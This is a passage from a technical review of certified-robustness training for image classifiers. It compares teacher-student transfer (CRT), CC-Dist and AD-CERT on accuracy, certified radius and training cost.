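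CRT also had higher certified accuracy than SmoothMix at radii 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on all three networks, which matters because ACR alone would be weak evidence of an improvement. Compared with plain noise training, CRT had lower accuracy at small radii and higher accuracy at large ones, as Sun and colleagues found for other methods with a high ACR. Clean accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose by 4 to 10 points, and training took 5% to 13% longer.

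Part of CRT's lead over SmoothMix comes from the training settings. When Vaishnavi and colleagues trained SmoothMix with the same 200 epochs, batch size and learning-rate schedule as CRT, its ACR rose to 0.528 on ResNeXt29, 0.559 on DLA and 0.547 on RegNetX. CRT was then slightly behind on DLA and still ahead on the other two. At σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, CRT matched or beat SmoothMix with its original settings in five of six comparisons.

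### Repeated transfer and the limit set by the teacher

A student can serve as the teacher for another student. Vaishnavi and colleagues transferred robustness from ResNet110 to ResNeXt29 (ACR 0.558), then to DLA (0.570) and then to RegNetX (0.559). Transferring directly from ResNet110 gave 0.554 for DLA and 0.564 for RegNetX, so robustness did not decline along the chain. Another chain started from a teacher trained with consistency regularisation and added a fourth transfer, to a vision transformer. The transformer reached an ACR of 0.535, compared with 0.416 when it was trained directly with consistency regularisation.

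On ImageNet, the teacher's own robustness limited the student much more. The table gives ACRs at σ = 0.5, measured on 500 test images.

| Teacher's training method | ResNet18 teacher | ResNet50 student | ResNet50 trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 0.684 | 0.820 |
| MACER | 0.574 | 0.576 | 0.653 |
| SmoothMix | 0.653 | 0.661 | 0.799 |

The larger students barely improved on their teachers, and direct training gave much higher ACRs. Vaishnavi and colleagues conclude that CRT remains effective on ImageNet, but these results support the narrower claim that a student becomes about as robust as its teacher. Using a small teacher to save time therefore makes the student much less robust than direct training would on this dataset. On CIFAR-10, students of small ResNet20 teachers came much closer to direct training, with ACRs of 0.519 to 0.540 against 0.531 to 0.550.

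The time saved on ImageNet is probably smaller too, although Vaishnavi and colleagues report no times for it. They ran SmoothAdv with one attack step and one noisy copy, which takes two forward-backward passes per image. CRT takes one, plus a forward pass through the teacher. Both methods trained for 90 epochs, so CRT would save less than half the time.

The teacher also has to be robust to noise. A network trained with CROWN-IBP had an ACR of only 0.064 after smoothing, and its student reached 0.065.

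### The break-even sum

If the teacher has to be trained first, transfer saves time overall once the number of students exceeds

teacher's time / (time for direct training − time for a CRT student).

The ResNet110 teacher took 18.98 hours.

| Network | Hours saved per student | Students needed to repay the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt29 | 40.41 | 1 |
| DLA | 32.14 | 1 |
| RegNetX | 11.95 | 2 |

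Training all three students takes 11.7 hours with CRT, 88% less than the 96.2 hours with SmoothMix. Including the teacher's training time, CRT takes 30.7 hours, 68% less than SmoothMix.

Training a smaller teacher first can save time even if the goal is a single network. Vaishnavi and colleagues trained a ResNet20 with SmoothMix and transferred its robustness to a ResNet110. The two runs took 10.07 hours together, about half the time needed to train the ResNet110 directly. The student's ACR was 0.540, compared with 0.550 for the directly trained network, and its clean accuracy was 1.2 points lower.

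Transfer saves much less time when the alternative is the faster method, consistency regularisation. If consistency regularisation takes twice as long as plain noise training, the three networks above would need about 21.4 hours. Transfer would need 21.3 hours, with 9.6 for a ResNet110 teacher trained with consistency regularisation and 11.7 for its three students. It would therefore take about as long as direct training for three networks, and longer for fewer. The students would still have higher ACRs, at 0.557, 0.565 and 0.558 compared with 0.528, 0.547 and 0.534.

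### CC-Dist: matching the teacher's features

In interval-based training, the teacher is a network trained against PGD attacks. Verifiers can rarely certify such networks. De Palma's CIFAR-10 teacher for radius 2/255 had 88.2% clean accuracy, but complete verification certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. The student has to learn from this teacher without becoming as hard to verify.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist (February 2026), adds a feature-matching term to the CC-IBP loss. The features are the values that enter the last linear layer. Let h be the student's features and t the teacher's features for the unaltered image. Ideally, the student's features would stay close to t under every allowed perturbation, which means minimising

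max ‖h(x + δ) − t‖², where the maximum runs over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

This maximum is as difficult to compute as the worst-case loss, so CC-Dist approximates it in the same way as CC-IBP. For each feature i, it mixes the value at the attacked image with the two interval bounds:

lowᵢ = (1 − α) · hᵢ(attacked image) + α · IBP lower bound

highᵢ = (1 − α) · hᵢ(attacked image) + α · IBP upper bound.

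The full loss is

CC-IBP loss + β · Σ max[(lowᵢ − tᵢ)², (highᵢ − tᵢ)²].

De Palma sets β to 5 divided by the number of features and uses the same α in both parts.

In the two-neuron network from the first section, the features are z₁ and z₂. The attacked input gives (1.0, 0.2), and IBP bounds z₁ between 0.9 and 1.3 and z₂ between 0 and 0.3. With α = 0.4, the mixed intervals are [0.96, 1.12] and [0.12, 0.24]. If the teacher's features are 1.2 and 0.1, the farthest endpoints are 0.96 and 0.24, and their squared distances from the teacher's features sum to 0.24² + 0.14² = 0.077. With β = 5/2, the matching term adds 0.193 to the CC-IBP loss of 0.683.

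The table shows clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, averaged over six runs. ImageNet64 is a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

| Benchmark | Student epochs | CC-IBP | CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 160 | 79.83% / 63.51% | 81.59% / 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 260 | 54.13% / 34.89% | 55.18% / 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 160 | 41.31% / 26.45% | 43.86% / 27.61% |
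| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 80 | 26.41% / 13.56% | 28.62% / 14.12% |

Only the certified accuracies at 8/255 have overlapping 95% confidence intervals. De Palma also added feature matching to SABR and MTL-IBP, which raised their clean accuracy by about 1.8 points at 2/255 and by 2.7 to 2.8 points on TinyImageNet, but made no clear difference at 8/255.

### AD-CERT: matching the teacher's outputs

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, introduced a simpler loss, AD-CERT, in June 2026. It matches class probabilities instead of features and keeps the teacher out of the interval bounds:

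(1 − α) · KL(P ‖ Q) + α · IBP loss,

where P contains the teacher's class probabilities for the unaltered image and Q the student's for the attacked image. The attack searches for a perturbation that harms the student.

AD-CERT is equivalent to MTL-IBP with the teacher's probabilities replacing the label in the attack loss. The two methods have the same gradients because the KL divergence and the cross-entropy differ only by a term that doesn't depend on the student.

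In the two-neuron example, the student's margin at the attacked input is 0.1, so it gives class A a probability of 0.525. If the teacher gives A a probability of 0.8, the KL divergence is 0.164. With α = 0.4, the AD-CERT loss is 0.6 × 0.164 + 0.4 × 0.744 = 0.396. The attack term is smallest when the student also gives A a probability of 0.8, at a margin of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. With an ordinary label, the attack loss would keep falling as the margin grew. Melis and colleagues suggest that having a finite target margin makes the loss smoother.

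On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT reached 65.08% certified and 79.21% clean accuracy at a perturbation radius of 2/255, and 35.84% certified and 53.69% clean accuracy at 8/255. Its certified accuracy was higher than that of MTL-IBP in *CTBENCH* by 0.67 points at 2/255 and 0.43 points at 8/255, with nearly the same clean accuracy.

Much of this lead disappears against a well-tuned MTL-IBP. In the search by Kaulen and colleagues, MTL-IBP came within 0.5 points of AD-CERT's certified accuracy at 2/255 and 0.1 points at 8/255, without a teacher. On TinyImageNet, AD-CERT reached 40.06% clean and 28.19% certified accuracy, while MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was 2.5 points higher with nearly the same clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues searched far more settings than Melis and colleagues, so AD-CERT might also improve with more tuning. Until someone runs that search, AD-CERT's small gains are not good evidence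 that a teacher raises the best achievable certified accuracy.

Over three runs per method at 8/255, certified accuracy averaged 35.78% for AD-CERT and 35.05% for MTL-IBP, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.90. With that much variation, by the formula in the second section, it would take about 14 runs of each method to establish the difference. MTL-IBP varied much less in *CTBENCH*, and three runs would be enough to establish AD-CERT's lead over MTL-IBP's average there, but *CTBENCH* used a different verifier.

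### The two teacher methods under the same conditions

Melis and colleagues also trained CC-Dist in their own code, with the same teacher, settings and verifier as AD-CERT. The last column gives the CC-Dist results from De Palma's comparison with earlier methods. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Benchmark | AD-CERT | CC-Dist, same conditions | CC-Dist, De Palma |
|---|---|---|---|
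| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% / 65.20% | 81.04% / 59.80% | 81.55% / 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.49% / 35.60% | 54.32% / 34.55% | 55.13% / 35.52% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.38% / 27.68% | 43.79% / 23.57% | 43.78% / 27.88% |

In the controlled comparison, CC-Dist's clean accuracy is 0.8 to 2.4 points higher than AD-CERT's, but its certified accuracy is 1.1 to 5.4 points lower. The advantage in clean accuracy also appears in De Palma's results, so it is credible, but the large gap in certified accuracy is not credible. CC-Dist's certified accuracy at the two small radii was 4 to 5 points higher in De Palma's experiments than in this comparison. Melis and colleagues used settings chosen for AD-CERT and acknowledge that tuning CC-Dist and its teacher could narrow the gap.

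By De Palma's figures, CC-Dist's clean accuracy at 2/255 is 2.3 points higher than AD-CERT's, and its certified accuracy is 0.6 points lower. CC-Dist is therefore the better starting point when the target requires high clean accuracy, and AD-CERT is better when certified accuracy matters most.

De Palma had also tried matching outputs, using a KL term on CC-IBP's mixed margins, and found it worse than matching features. AD-CERT applies its KL term only to the attacked outputs. Successful output matching may therefore depend on leaving out the interval bounds, but nobody has compared the two versions directly.

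### How many epochs the teacher needs

AD-CERT students train on the *CTBENCH* schedules, which take 160 epochs at 2/255 and 240 at 8/255. Training the teacher adds more epochs, but it can be short. Melis and colleagues compared teachers trained for 30 and 240 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using both PGD and EDAC. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks. The student columns give clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

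| Teacher | Teacher's clean accuracy | Teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack | AD-CERT student | CC-Dist student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 240 epochs | 78.71% | 35.93% | 53.17% / 35.21% | 52.35% / 33.75% |
| PGD, 30 epochs | 76.14% | 42.55% | 53.90% / 35.61% | 54.44% / 34.81% |
| EDAC, 240 epochs | 78.95% | 42.48% | 53.49% / 35.60% | 54.32% / 34.55% |
| EDAC, 30 epochs | 73.55% | 41.99% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 54.33% / 34.68% |

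The 30-epoch teachers produced slightly better students in every case. Most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, so it is safest to conclude only that training the teacher for 240 epochs brings no benefit at this radius. The short and long schedules also used different optimisers and learning rates, so the differences may not be due to the number of epochs alone.

A 30-epoch teacher reduces AD-CERT's total training at 8/255 from 480 epochs to 270. De Palma also used 30-epoch teachers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet64, but trained the teacher for 100 epochs on TinyImageNet, where a longer schedule helped.

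De Palma measured the extra training time on one RTX 8000 card.

| Benchmark | CC-IBP | CC-Dist student | Teacher | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 15,680 s | 16,050 s | 2,200 s | 17% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 16,000 s | 16,530 s | 2,200 s | 17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 52,460 s | 54,320 s | 34,700 s | 70% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 309,500 s | 322,800 s | 108,900 s | 39% |

The matching term adds only 2% to 4% to training time, and training the teacher accounts for the rest of the increase. At the speed De Palma measured on CIFAR-10, a 240-epoch teacher would take nearly 18,000 seconds to train, longer than the student takes.

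The time CC-Dist adds on CIFAR-10 is enough for about 26 more epochs of CC-IBP at 2/255, or 45 at 8/255. De Palma did not test running these extra epochs instead. At 2/255, they would probably help less than CC-Dist does, since plain IBP improved little between 160 and 240 epochs at 8/255.

At 2/255, CC-Dist adds more time to verification than the teacher adds to training. De Palma estimated from 500 images that verifying the whole test set would take 109,700 seconds for the CC-Dist network and 70,890 seconds for the CC-IBP network. That difference is about 15 times the added training time.

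Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT trains in 26,600 seconds at 2/255 and 15,900 at 8/255 on part of an A100 card. They timed no other method on the same hardware, so the overhead can only be estimated. Each batch needs the same computation as MTL-IBP plus one forward pass through the teacher. If a forward pass takes a third as long as a forward and backward pass together, the teacher's pass adds about 3% with the eight-step attack used at 2/255 and 11% with the single-step attack used at 8/255, not counting the time to train the teacher.

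### When a robust teacher does not help

A more robust teacher does not always produce a more robust student. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) studied students that learn a teacher's probabilities on attacked images, as in the attack term of AD-CERT. With some teachers, the students showed robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on training images but falls on test images.

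Lee and Chung traced this to training images that a given architecture cannot learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 models of each architecture, using six methods with ten seeds each, and collected the images that every model misclassified at its most robust epoch. They found 8,979 such images for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the much larger WRN-34-10.

Problems arise when the teacher is confident about images the student cannot learn. Lee and Chung analysed a two-layer student that cannot represent one of two useful features. If the teacher is uncertain and gives both classes a probability of 0.5 on images that depend on this feature, the student can match it without learning anything about them. Matching a confident teacher requires a large margin, which the student can reach only by memorising noise in those images. Lee and Chung proved that this noise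 eventually outweighs the feature the student has learned. They recommend choosing a teacher whose predictions on the unlearnable images have high entropy, meaning that the probability is spread over several classes.

This evidence concerns adversarial training and resistance to attacks, not certified accuracy. The mismatch could be worse in certified training, because a certified student can fit much less than its teacher. At 8/255, the AD-CERT student had 53.7% clean accuracy and its teacher 73.6%. But the interval loss limits how much noise the student can memorise. The best AD-CERT settings at 8/255 also used no L1 penalty, which suggests that overfitting was not a serious problem there.

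In a few certified-training experiments, a teacher's own scores poorly predicted its student's. On TinyImageNet, De Palma replaced the usual CNN-7 teacher with a PreActResNet18 that had higher clean accuracy (50.9% against 47.2%) and resisted attacks better. The student's clean accuracy fell from 44.08% to 43.03%, and its certified accuracy fell from 27.40% to 26.09%. Overconfidence could explain this, but so could the change of architecture or the teacher's shorter training, which lasted 30 epochs instead of 100.

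An ordinarily trained teacher hurt CC-Dist but still helped AD-CERT. At 2/255, replacing the robust teacher with an ordinary one lowered CC-Dist's certified accuracy from 64.60% to 62.52%, below the 63.50% of CC-IBP without a teacher. At 8/255, Melis and colleagues found that AD-CERT reached 35.37% with an ordinary teacher and 35.84% with a robust one, while CC-IBP reached 34.80%. If these single runs are representative, about half of AD-CERT's gain over CC-IBP does not depend on the teacher's robustness.

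Nobody has tested Lee and Chung's entropy rule on certified students. Someone who already has several certified networks could test it with little work, by finding the training images that all of them misclassify and comparing the entropy of candidate teachers on those images before training a student.
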